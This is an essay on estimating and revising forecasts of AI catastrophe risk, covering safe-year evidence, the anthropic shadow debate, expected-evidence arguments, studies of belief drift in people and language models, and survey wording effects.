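A safe year is evidence for one possible world over another only if it is more likely in the first. If the annual hazard is zero in one world and 10% in the other, the probabilities of a safe year are 100% and 90%. If the hazards are zero and 0.2%, the probabilities are 100% and 99.8%, so a safe year lowers a 50% credence in the dangerous world only to 49.95%. Halving the odds of the dangerous world would take about 350 such years.

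Now suppose that the dangerous world has a hazard of 0.2% a year until the end of 2046 and 10% a year afterward. Twenty safe years leave the forecaster's credence in that world at 49%, so she estimates a hazard of about 0.1% for 2046 and 4.9% for 2047. The two safe decades barely lower the second figure.

If AI is a step risk, an observer may learn nothing about how dangerous the step is from the safe years before it. A year in which nobody builds a system able to overpower humanity is just as likely to be safe whether such a system would have a 5% or a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Similarly, someone who has cycled across a bridge every day for ten years has learned little about whether it could carry a lorry. The safe years can still be evidence that the step is further away than the observer thought.

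"People have worried about this for years and nothing has happened" is a good argument against anyone who thought the hazard in those years was high, but a poor one against someone who expected them to be fairly safe and is worried about the 2040s.

### Near misses

Years that nearly ended in catastrophe seem to be stronger evidence, but the direction is not obvious. Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, responds to the view that a long list of near misses makes a catastrophe more likely in the next high-risk year. He compares two hypotheses, that such a year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and that it has a 5% chance. Twenty high-risk years in a row without a catastrophe have a probability of about one in a million under the first and 36% under the second, so they favour the second by a factor of about 375,000.

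But many near misses also suggest that high-risk years are common. To combine the two effects, Grilo uses versions of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past cases. In the standard version, after N near-miss years out of T years in total, the chance that next year is high-risk is (1 + N)/(2 + T), and the chance that a high-risk year ends in catastrophe is 1/(2 + N). For a period of eighty years, these formulas give:

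| Near-miss years | Next year is high-risk | A high-risk year ends in catastrophe | Catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 13% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 50% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Near misses raise the chance of a catastrophe next year, as many people think, but not because each high-risk year looks deadlier. Here they can at most double that chance, and most of the increase comes from the first few. Grilo adds that a long run of near misses should make us doubt that they were near misses.

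The factor of two depends on the 50% starting chance that a high-risk year ends in catastrophe. With a starting chance of 10%, ten near misses raise next year's probability more than fivefold under his general formula. The calculation also assumes that people can recognise high-risk years, that such years are equally common throughout the period, and that each is equally likely to end in catastrophe. The last two assumptions are reasonable for some hazards, but not for AI if AI systems are getting more capable. Containing an incident in 2026 is only modest evidence that people could contain a similar one involving a much more capable system.

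### Nobody could have seen the alternative

The analysis so far treats survival as evidence. An old objection is that survival can't be evidence, at least when the catastrophe would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. On this view, the forecaster's credence in the dangerous world should stay at 50% and her stated hazard at 5%, however many safe years go by.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is the best-known source for this kind of reasoning. It mainly concerns natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from the geological record. In its example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. So 50% of possible histories have no eruption, and 5% have one that people survive. Among the histories with survivors,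 only 5/55, or about 9%, include an eruption. Observers who took that 9% for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

The factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving falls to zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to end humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*. For example, we could not find traces of a 100 km asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here.

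*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies the same worry to cosmic disasters, including any that a particle collider might set off, and looks for evidence that survival can't distort. It uses the rate at which planets form to calculate when intelligent species should arise if these disasters are rare or common. Given how late humanity appeared, it concludes that such disasters strike a habitable planet no more than about once per billion years. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and thinks it shortens estimates of the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it.

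### Replies to the anthropic shadow

The eruption calculation is correct, but it starts from a known chance of 50%, whereas the forecaster wants to infer the chance. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, shows why this matters with the example of a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. On average, inhabitants who still see a blue sky will have recorded fewer catastrophes than expected from the true rate. They could argue, as Ćirković and colleagues do, that they should therefore raise their estimate of the rate.

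They would be wrong, because a blue sky is evidence of a low rate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a century is either 80% or 20%, and a catastrophe turns the sky green nine times in ten. The inhabitants see a blue sky and find no catastrophe on record. An empty record is four times as likely if the chance is 20% as it is if the chance is 80%. Among blue-sky planets alone, it is only about 1.4 times as likely, which is the bias that the shadow argument describes. But a blue sky is also about 2.9 times as likely if the chance is 20%, and multiplying the two factors gives four again. The inhabitants can therefore estimate the rate from the number of catastrophes and ignore the colour of the sky.

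Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to explain why the second factor disappears when the penalty is death rather than a green sky. They could answer that people who exist can never be surprised to exist. The post tests this answer with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, then pull the trigger and survive. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer it for a second round. But people who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in a thousand.

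Planning before the first shot gives the same answer as treating survival as evidence. A plan for the second round matters only if the player survives to carry it out, and in 99.9% of the futures where she does, she is holding the safer gun. A sensible player could therefore decide to keep the gun in advance, without learning anything from surviving, but her plan would already take her survival into account. Jonas Moss, a commenter who at first defended the shadow, came to think it looked incoherent to take one's existence as given when learning but not when choosing what to do.

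The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the most developed case against the shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He denies that the impossibility of finding our own extinction in the past biases our estimates in the way that interviewing only survivors would. He argues in part that someone whose existence is at stake has evidence about the risk equivalent to that of a Martian who isn't in danger. In the two-world case, a Martian watching the Earth could have seen either outcome, so nobody would object if she lowered her credence in the dangerous world to 47.4% after a safe year. The forecaster knows everything the Martian knows, so to stay at 50%, the forecaster would have to agree that the Martian is right to lower her credence and still refuse to do the same.

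The remaining part of the original argument is a warning against treating an event's past frequency as its probability, a point Trammell made in forum comments on Thomas's paper. If an event has never happened, its past frequency is zero, which underestimates the probability. The same is true of rain in a place where it has not rained yet, and it has nothing to do with observers. In both cases, one should start from a reasonable prior estimate and lower it as time passes without the event.

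It is less clear how people should reason about their own existence in general. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes two of the main rival principles. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you had been picked at random from a larger population of observers. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence supports hypotheses that made it more likely. Neither principle keeps the forecaster's probability of the dangerous world at 50%. Suppose there is one planet, its history lasts at most two years, and equally many people live in each year. A randomly picked observer is in the second year with probability 50% in the safe world and 45% in the dangerous one, so the probability of the dangerous world becomes 45/95 = 47.4%. Self-indication favours worlds with more people, but all worlds that reach a second year have the same number, so the answer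 is again 47.4%.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, self-sampling produces the shadow only if there are many inhabited planets and you count yourself as a sample from just those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. The post also argues that the shadow shares a weakness with the *doomsday argument*, which infers from our early place in history that humanity will probably not last long. Bostrom, one of the shadow's proponents, rejects the doomsday argument in his book *Anthropic Bias* because its conclusion depends too much on which observers one counts.

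### The average when one branch is empty

The two sides disagree about which futures the forecaster should include in her average. If survival is evidence, she includes all of them, even those in which nobody is left to hold the 100% credence, and the average is 50%, as before.

She knows in advance that her credence will then fall in every future where she still has one. If she averaged over only those futures, she would conclude that her credence should already be 47.4%. The same reasoning would apply to every later year, so she would become certain that there is no danger without observing a single safe year.

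Someone who believes in the shadow avoids this by staying at 50% after a safe year. Her average over futures with observers is then 50%, which matches her current probability, but her average over all futures is 5% × 100% + 95% × 50% = 52.5%. She therefore satisfies the averaging rule only by leaving out the catastrophe. She also violates conditionalization, because her own figures imply a 47.4% probability of the dangerous world given a safe year, yet she plans to stay at 50% when she learns that the year was safe.

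A bookmaker can exploit this. He buys a ticket from her today for $47.40 that pays $100 if the world turns out to be the dangerous one, and they agree that a catastrophe in the coming year cancels the deal. After a safe year, she is willing to buy the ticket back for $50, so she loses $2.60 whenever the deal isn't cancelled.

For AI, whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference while the hazard is small. If the annual hazard is either zero or 0.2%, someone who starts with 50% credence in the higher hazard and counts survival as evidence will be at 49.5% after ten safe years, while someone who doesn't count it will stay at 50%. The gap would become large only after several years at a high hazard. The objection is also much weaker if people would live through the catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, because survivors could observe that it had happened.

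## When a predictable rise in credence is a mistake

Suppose the three-decade forecaster has a colleague who accepts all her figures, including the 10% probability of a catastrophe between 2027 and 2056. He adds that AI will be much more dangerous in 2036 than it is now. He expects that if there has been no catastrophe by then, his probability of one in those same thirty years will be 15% on average.

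He should then be at about 16% already, since 1% × 100% + 99% × 15% = 15.9%. The growing danger doesn't justify the expected rise, because his 10% already includes it. By his own figures, a safe decade with no other news should lower his credence to 9.1%. Even expecting to be at 10% after a safe decade would be a small error, because the 1% chance of a catastrophe would raise his average future credence to 10.9%.

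### Carlsmith's revision

Carlsmith found this kind of error in his own 2021 estimate of 5%. He gave a 65% chance that people would develop advanced AI agents, so his estimate implied a credence of only about 8% once those agents existed. He expected his credence to be higher than that when he faced them. If he expected it to be 20%, for instance, his 2021 estimate should have been 65% × 20% = 13%.

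His estimate soon more than doubled. By the 1/x limit, he should have given that less than a 50% chance of ever happening. The doubling alone doesn't prove a mistake, since things with a 40% chance happen often. A stronger sign is that he could see the problem without any news from the world, just by comparing his total with how he expected to react.

He thinks the mismatch arose because he accepted the arguments about AI without feeling that they described something real. In 2023, for example, he read a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a game-like world and held a Valentine's Day party. Afterward he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

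Fully expected evidence can't justify much change in credence. If someone had given 95% probability to seeing such a paper, reading it could have multiplied their credence in any claim by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Carlsmith uses a friend's phrase, "noticing your non-confusion", for catching yourself being surprised by something you had predicted.

The later reaction isn't always better. It can be too strong, like the nervous flyer's, or too weak. Carlsmith points out that people get used to things quickly, and a machine that plans or passes a coding interview may seem harmless because people encounter it in an ordinary flat on an ordinary day.

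He also warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. Suppose someone once put the risk at 0.00002% and, after some frightening demonstrations, now feels inclined to say 20%. That is a millionfold increase, and by her old estimate she had at most a one in a million chance of ever making it. She might therefore settle on a number below 20%. But her old estimate may have been far too low, and she probably never worked out what she would believe after each possible observation. Conservation of expected evidence can show that her old beliefs were inconsistent, but it gives her no reason to keep them.

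### Checking a predicted rise

The colleague's 15% may still not be a mistake if he has described it badly. We can check the dates and the event first. If in 2036 he will be talking about "the next thirty years", his window will run to 2066 and include a decade that the 10% leaves out. If he means extinction now but in 2036 will count any permanent loss of control over AI, the two figures are for different events. The difference needs explaining only if both figures are for the same event in 2027–2056.

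We next need to know whether 15% is his average or only the figure he thinks most likely. If it is his average over the safe futures, he may repeat that the 2040s will be more dangerous than the 2020s. We can test this excuse by comparing the hazards he expects to state in 2036 with his current forecasts, which are 3.0% for the second decade and 6.25% for the third, or 9.1% together. To be at 15% in 2036, he would have to raise them to about 5% and 10.5%. He already forecast the increase from 1% in the first decade to 3.0% in the second, so it gives him no reason to go above 9.1%. If he expects to say 5% on average when the second decade begins, he should forecast 5% for it now.

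Suppose he answers that he meant only a 50% chance of being at 15%. Those futures contribute 7.5 points to his average, and a catastrophe in the first decade contributes 1 point. For the average to be 10%, the other 49% of futures must contribute 1.5 points, so the credence he would hold in those futures must average about 3%.

So he needs some possible good news that is about as likely as not and would lower his credence to 3%. It might be a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do, or a long slump in AI progress. If he can name such news and it would reassure him that much, his 10% can stand. If he admits that it would only lower his credence to 8%, his average future credence is 7.5 + 1 + 3.9 = 12.4%, and he should raise his credence to that now.

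People who predict that they will become more worried often imagine the possible bad news clearly but the good news only vaguely. It helps to write down the possible good news first, with its probability and the credence they would have after learning it.

### Testing a record of forecasts

Most people never say what they expect to believe later, so researchers look for errors in people's past forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's credence, so uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They then compare the fall in uncertainty with the movement in credence, which is the sum of its squared changes. If the forecaster updates rationally, the two should be equal on average.

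The proof takes one line. If a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's next credence q averages p, so the right side averages zero, whatever the evidence.

Two coin tosses give a simple example. Before the first toss, the credence in two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

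Thomas Kwa's figure of 2,500 one-point steps from 50%, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, follows from the same equality, because the uncertainty at 50% is 0.25, which is 2,500 times the square of 0.01. Starting from 20% takes 1,600 steps on average. Starting from the three-decade forecaster's 10% takes 900, or thirty a year if the evidence arrives evenly until 2056. Steps ten times as large use up the uncertainty a hundred times as fast, so ten-point steps from 50% number 25 on average.

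These are averages, and a single case can be far from them. Starting at 1%, a credence needs 99 one-point steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time the first step takes it to zero. Counting steps can still help identify a problem. One reader of Kwa's post noticed that his probability of doom moved by five points every one to three weeks. He calculated that, starting from 50%, he should expect about a hundred such moves in ten years, or ten a year, and concluded that he was changing his mind too much.

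Some of that movement may only be mood. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the story of an AI takeover sounds oddly specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. Such swings add up quickly. If a forecaster's considered view stays at 10% but her daily answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, each change adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to her movement on average. Eighteen changes would total 0.09, which is all the movement she should expect over thirty years. She could avoid most of this extra movement by averaging her answers over a few weeks before comparing them with older ones.

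Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting could explain this excess only if the reporting errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a credence of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move them too much in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had much less excess movement, at under 5%.

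The test isn't ideal for catching someone whose credence always drifts towards greater worry. The term (2p − 1)(p − q) measures drift towards 50%, so an upward drift counts as too much movement when it starts from 10% and as too little when it starts from 80%. The excess and the shortfall can cancel out when a researcher combines many questions. If the drift starts at exactly 50%, the term is zero. A better test for drift in one particular direction is to check whether the average change is zero.

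### Language models that reinforce their first opinion

*Martingale Score*, the 2025 paper on whether language models revise their beliefs as a Bayesian would, uses a different test. Its score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a belief from the starting belief, and a Bayesian's score should be zero. With a score of 0.1, if a model starts out 50 percentage points more confident in one claim than in another, the gap grows by an average of 5 points per reasoning step.

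The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to stick to their first view. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the claim.

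When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. The models tended to become more confident in their initial views, and telling them to think critically barely reduced this tendency. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero. The shift toward initial views was weaker in debates between two copies of the same model, where none of the eighteen scores on forecasting questions was clearly different from zero.

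This score would not detect the colleague's mistake. If each of his credences rose by five points a year, whatever its starting level, the slope of the fitted line would be zero. The rise would appear in the intercept, which the score leaves out.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, five newer models chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results. They made the opposite error, changing their beliefs too much in response to new data, especially after the first batch. The two findings are compatible because the earlier study looked at how models reason without searching for new evidence, while these models received new results in every round.

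The 2026 study also found that noisy measurements distort both tests. When its researchers added realistic noise to the beliefs of a simulated perfect Bayesian, the uncorrected Martingale Score was −0.035 instead of zero, and the movement test wrongly showed too much movement. Such noise lowers the score, so it can't explain the positive scores in the 2025 study.

Drift in a model's average belief is easiest to see when researchers can run the same situation many times. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its own earlier answers in view but no other evidence. Averaged over many runs, its probabilities for the possible answers shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled, whereas a Bayesian's average probabilities would have stayed level throughout.

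### One upward run

Nobody can rerun the last few years of AI progress to see how a person's worry would have changed on average. We have only one history for each person, and a steady rise in worry over that history can be rational.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose there are 100 days left and an observer gives him a 50% chance. Each day without a gaffe raises her credence slightly, and if he never makes one, it rises 100 times in a row, to 100%. She has a 50% chance of producing that record, yet its total movement is only about 0.003, compared with an expected 0.25. So no single record of small movements can be statistical proof that someone isn't a Bayesian. Even large movements are weak evidence until there are many of them. By Augenblick and Rabin's limits, a forecaster who starts at 10% would have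 to swing to 30% and back about twenty-one times before her record alone would count against her at the usual 5% level.

In a Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky took a harsher view of people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", suggesting that a slightly better Bayesian would have jumped ahead of them years earlier. Lewis (2023) quotes the post in *Rational predictions often update predictably* and disagrees, arguing that we can't reliably infer irrationality from a steady trend, or skill from having been ahead of one.

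Lewis imagines ten questions on which most forecasters correctly give 90%. One person gives 99% to all of them. Nine of the events happen, and as the evidence comes in, the others move towards his figure nine times out of ten, which makes him look prescient. But by squared error, the usual measure, his forecasts are about 9% worse than their original ones, because his one big miss outweighs his small gains on the other nine questions.

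Lewis would distinguish sluggish updating from sound updating by looking at many resolved questions. If a forecaster's first estimates are well calibrated but her revised ones become increasingly underconfident, she is probably updating too slowly. For instance, events to which she gives 80% after several revisions might happen 90% of the time. Nobody can have a record like this for AI catastrophe, but a forecaster can build one on shorter-term questions about AI, such as when a model will pass a certain test. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters usually make the opposite mistakes, being overconfident and giving too much weight to recent news.

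A large panel recently made an upward revision of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In nine months, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

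Both forecasts were for 2040, so the rise came from people changing their minds, not from a moving window. That doesn't mean they should have seen the change coming. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one level. They had also lived through the same nine months of AI news. If that news was surprising, it would have moved many of them together, so their answers aren't 264 independent tests.

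The revision is also weak evidence about catastrophe, because a technology can transform society for better or worse. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive.

If the average kept rising in every survey for several years, it would be more reasonable to suspect that panelists were reacting too slowly, though a long run of surprising progress could produce the same pattern. A quicker test would be for the institute to ask each panelist what answer they expect, on average, to give next time. Yudkowsky suggested something similar when he wondered whether the forecasting site Metaculus would do better by forecasting what its own forecast would be in three years. A panelist who says 8.06 now and expects to say 8.3 next time would need to explain why their answer isn't already 8.3. The question has to be about the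 panelist's own answer, since someone can coherently expect *other* people to become more worried.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when a trend comes from an error, continuing it to its end may make things worse. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears that one person after another has come to believe a claim. Each announcement is some evidence, but the same facts may have persuaded all these people. A listener who treats every announcement as independent evidence will raise their credence too far.

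Suppose the three-decade forecaster, who starts at 10%, reads a worrying test result that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. Her odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, a credence of about 18%. Over the next few months, four colleagues tell her they have become more worried because of the same result. She doubles her odds each time, so her credence rises from 18% to 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%.

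If her colleagues added no evidence of their own, she should go back to 18%. If some of them had checked the test carefully, her credence should be somewhat higher, because their checking is evidence too. An observer who saw only this series might instead tell her to go to 100% immediately.

Both faults are plausible because people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports this pattern in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. A steady stream of minor AI news could therefore push someone's credence in AI risk too high, while someone who reacted too little to a major advance might spend the next few years catching up. The two could look alike from outside, but the first person should lower their credence and the second should raise it at once.

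To find out which they are, they can list what changed their mind, cross out repeats, and note how likely each item seemed beforehand. Another reader in the same discussion did something like this after his forecast for the arrival of advanced AI moved from around 2050 to the early 2030s. One item on his list was that language models kept improving as developers made them larger. He had given a 30% chance to that trend stopping, so seeing it continue could have multiplied his credence in an early arrival by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. He also noted that his probability of doom fell slightly when he saw everyone else finally becoming alarmed.

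## How people misjudge annual and cumulative figures

People make mistakes when reading others' figures as well as when revising their own. A constant 1% annual chance of a flood is the same risk as a 26% chance of at least one flood over thirty years, but people tend to react much more strongly to the 26% figure.

### One trip or forty thousand

In the 1970s most American motorists knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggested that motorists were thinking about one trip at a time. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, and people easily ignore odds like these. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, these odds add up to a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

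One experiment recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in a university newspaper. One group read the risk of driving as odds per trip, and 10% expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt. The other group read the odds for 40,000 trips, and 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

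However, the first group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the second group read that they were "quite important". So the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the odds alone. It also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the new attitudes might not last.

An earlier experiment helps explain why small probabilities have so little effect. People playing a farm management game could insure against several hazards, all with the same average loss and the same premium. When the chance of a loss was 25%, 73% bought insurance. When it was 0.2%, only 33% did, even though they would have lost the farm if it happened.

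Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect with flooding in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. In two of their studies, people who were told the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as thirty years, thought the danger was greater than people who were told the risk for one year.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six high-stakes experiments in which participants chose between a certain small loss, like an insurance premium, and a small chance of a much larger one. Seeing the cumulative probability made participants more willing to accept the certain loss. The effect stayed the same size over repeated decisions, even though people who decide repeatedly and see the results often come to trust their own experience over the stated odds.

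The experiments also tested whether people notice how long a period a cumulative probability covers. A 26% chance of a flood over 30 years means about 1% a year, while 26% over 200 years means only 0.15% a year. Someone who looked only at the 26% would react the same way to both. The size of the cumulative probability strongly affected people's choices, but less so when the period was longer, so people seem to take some account of the period.

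### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

People who have to work out a cumulative risk for themselves tend to underestimate it. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, note that the average underestimate may combine one group that guesses far too low with another that guesses slightly too high. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports a similar spread in people's guesses about the risk of exposure at events of different sizes. The average guess was only 2.5 percentage points too low, but many individuals were badly wrong in one direction or the other.

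People can overestimate a cumulative risk by adding up the separate risks. Fansher and colleagues' teaching material contains what looks like an example. On the day before Thanksgiving 2020, they showed some of their 1,592 participants, step by step, how a 4% infection rate leads to a 40% risk at a dinner for ten, which is ten times 4%. If the guests' chances of being infected are independent, the risk that at least one of them is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. It would be 40% only if two infected people never sat at the same table. Adding can even give an impossible total, such as 120% for sixty years at 2% a year, when the cumulative risk is 70%.

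A second mistake is to ignore the period a forecast covers. Someone who hears "10% by 2050" from one forecaster and "10% by 2100" from another may think the two agree. If both assume a constant hazard from 2027, the first forecaster's implied annual figure is about three times as high as the second's.

A third is to divide a cumulative figure evenly. A reader who sees "10% by 2100" might divide 10% by the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and conclude that the risk next year is about 0.14%. That is right if the hazard is constant. But the same 10% is compatible with very different figures for 2027:

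| How the 10% is spread over 2027–2100 | Hazard in 2027 |
|---|---|
| The hazard rises in a straight line from almost zero | 0.004% |
| The hazard is constant | 0.14% |
| 9 points fall in the first ten years, at a constant hazard, and 1 point later | 0.94% |

The highest figure is more than two hundred times the lowest, so very little can be inferred about next year's risk from "10% by 2100". The seat belt study can't show how often people make the mistake of dividing a cumulative risk evenly, because it assumed the same risk on every trip, and in that case dividing evenly is nearly correct.

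The mistake can make a consistent AI forecaster look inconsistent. If a reader spreads the three-decade forecaster's 10% evenly across the years, he will think she expects a hazard of about 0.35% every year. He may then think her figure of about 0.6% for 2050 shows that she has become more worried, although she forecast it from the start.

### Asking AI researchers in different words

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public. For AI researchers, the best evidence is about how they respond to different wordings of a question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The answers are now three years old, so they are better evidence of the effect of wording than of what researchers currently believe.

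Each researcher answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The last column comes from the 2025 journal version by Grace and colleagues.

| Cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
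| Human inability to control advanced AI, no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The 100-year limit made little difference. The means differ by 1.8 points, and if the limit had no effect, variation in the answers would still produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

The researchers may have paid little attention to the limit, or they may have thought almost all the danger would come in the next century. The second view is coherent, but it requires the hazard to fall later, because a constant hazard that gives 14.4% in a century gives 79% in a thousand years. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, since nobody answered both versions.

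The answers to the question about losing control are harder to explain. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Yet the researchers gave the narrower event higher estimates, and the gap in the means is too large to attribute easily to chance. Perhaps they found a catastrophe easier to imagine when the question described how it would happen.

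Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they use different versions to check whether the answers depend on wording. She points out that if the chance is 5% within 100 years, it must be at least 5% for all time. That makes 5% a reasonable lower limit for the median answer without a deadline, but it doesn't show that people who saw the deadline took it into account.

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people at every task. Some researchers gave the probability that this would be possible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until they would consider it 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues didn't know which wording was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, and the combined forecast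 was 2047.

If one survey used only one wording and a later survey used only the other, readers could mistake this gap for a large change of opinion. The combined date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but both surveys used both wordings, so the wording does not explain that change.

The wording of a question can affect whether the same people appear to have changed their opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 researchers who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not significant in the main statistical tests. Separate analyses for each wording found a significant change among researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03) and no sign of one among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). Both groups were small, so the difference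 between them may be partly due to chance.

The largest wording effect that Grace and colleagues mention comes from a 2023 study by Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who answered a differently worded question. Grace doubts that this applies to AI researchers. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated the effect, and researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects on society give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't.

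*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question without a time limit. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the question included an extra phrase, and people picked a range instead of typing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed. The comparison therefore can't show how much anyone's opinion had changed.

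People can also misreport the answers. In a forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which is about an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a report drew criticism for presenting one result as an ordinary probability. The panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and their average answer was 23%. Someone could expect 23% of a panel to choose a description but think the probability that it is true is very different. The institute corrected the wording.

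AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 results appear to be the latest AI Impacts has published.

Experts in other fields also have trouble with uncertainty. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* cites research on expert airspace operators who knew that weather forecasts were uncertain but didn't allow for this properly in their decisions. It recommends against assuming that people can calculate cumulative risk in their heads. Wording will probably affect expert forecasts of AI catastrophe, since it has affected AI researchers' answers to similar questions. It is less certain that experts will react more strongly to long-period figures or underestimate cumulative risk, because the studies that found these effects tested lay people. Forecasters who regularly convert between annual and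 cumulative figures may do better.

### Reducing one period's risk or the total

People can also easily confuse the two quantities when they discuss how much good a safety measure would do. Suppose a measure halves the three-decade forecaster's hazard for 2027–2036, from 1% to 0.5%, and doesn't change the later hazards. Someone advertising the measure could truthfully say that it halves the risk in the coming decade, but her cumulative risk would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. Halving the hazard for 2047–2056 instead would lower her cumulative risk to 7%.

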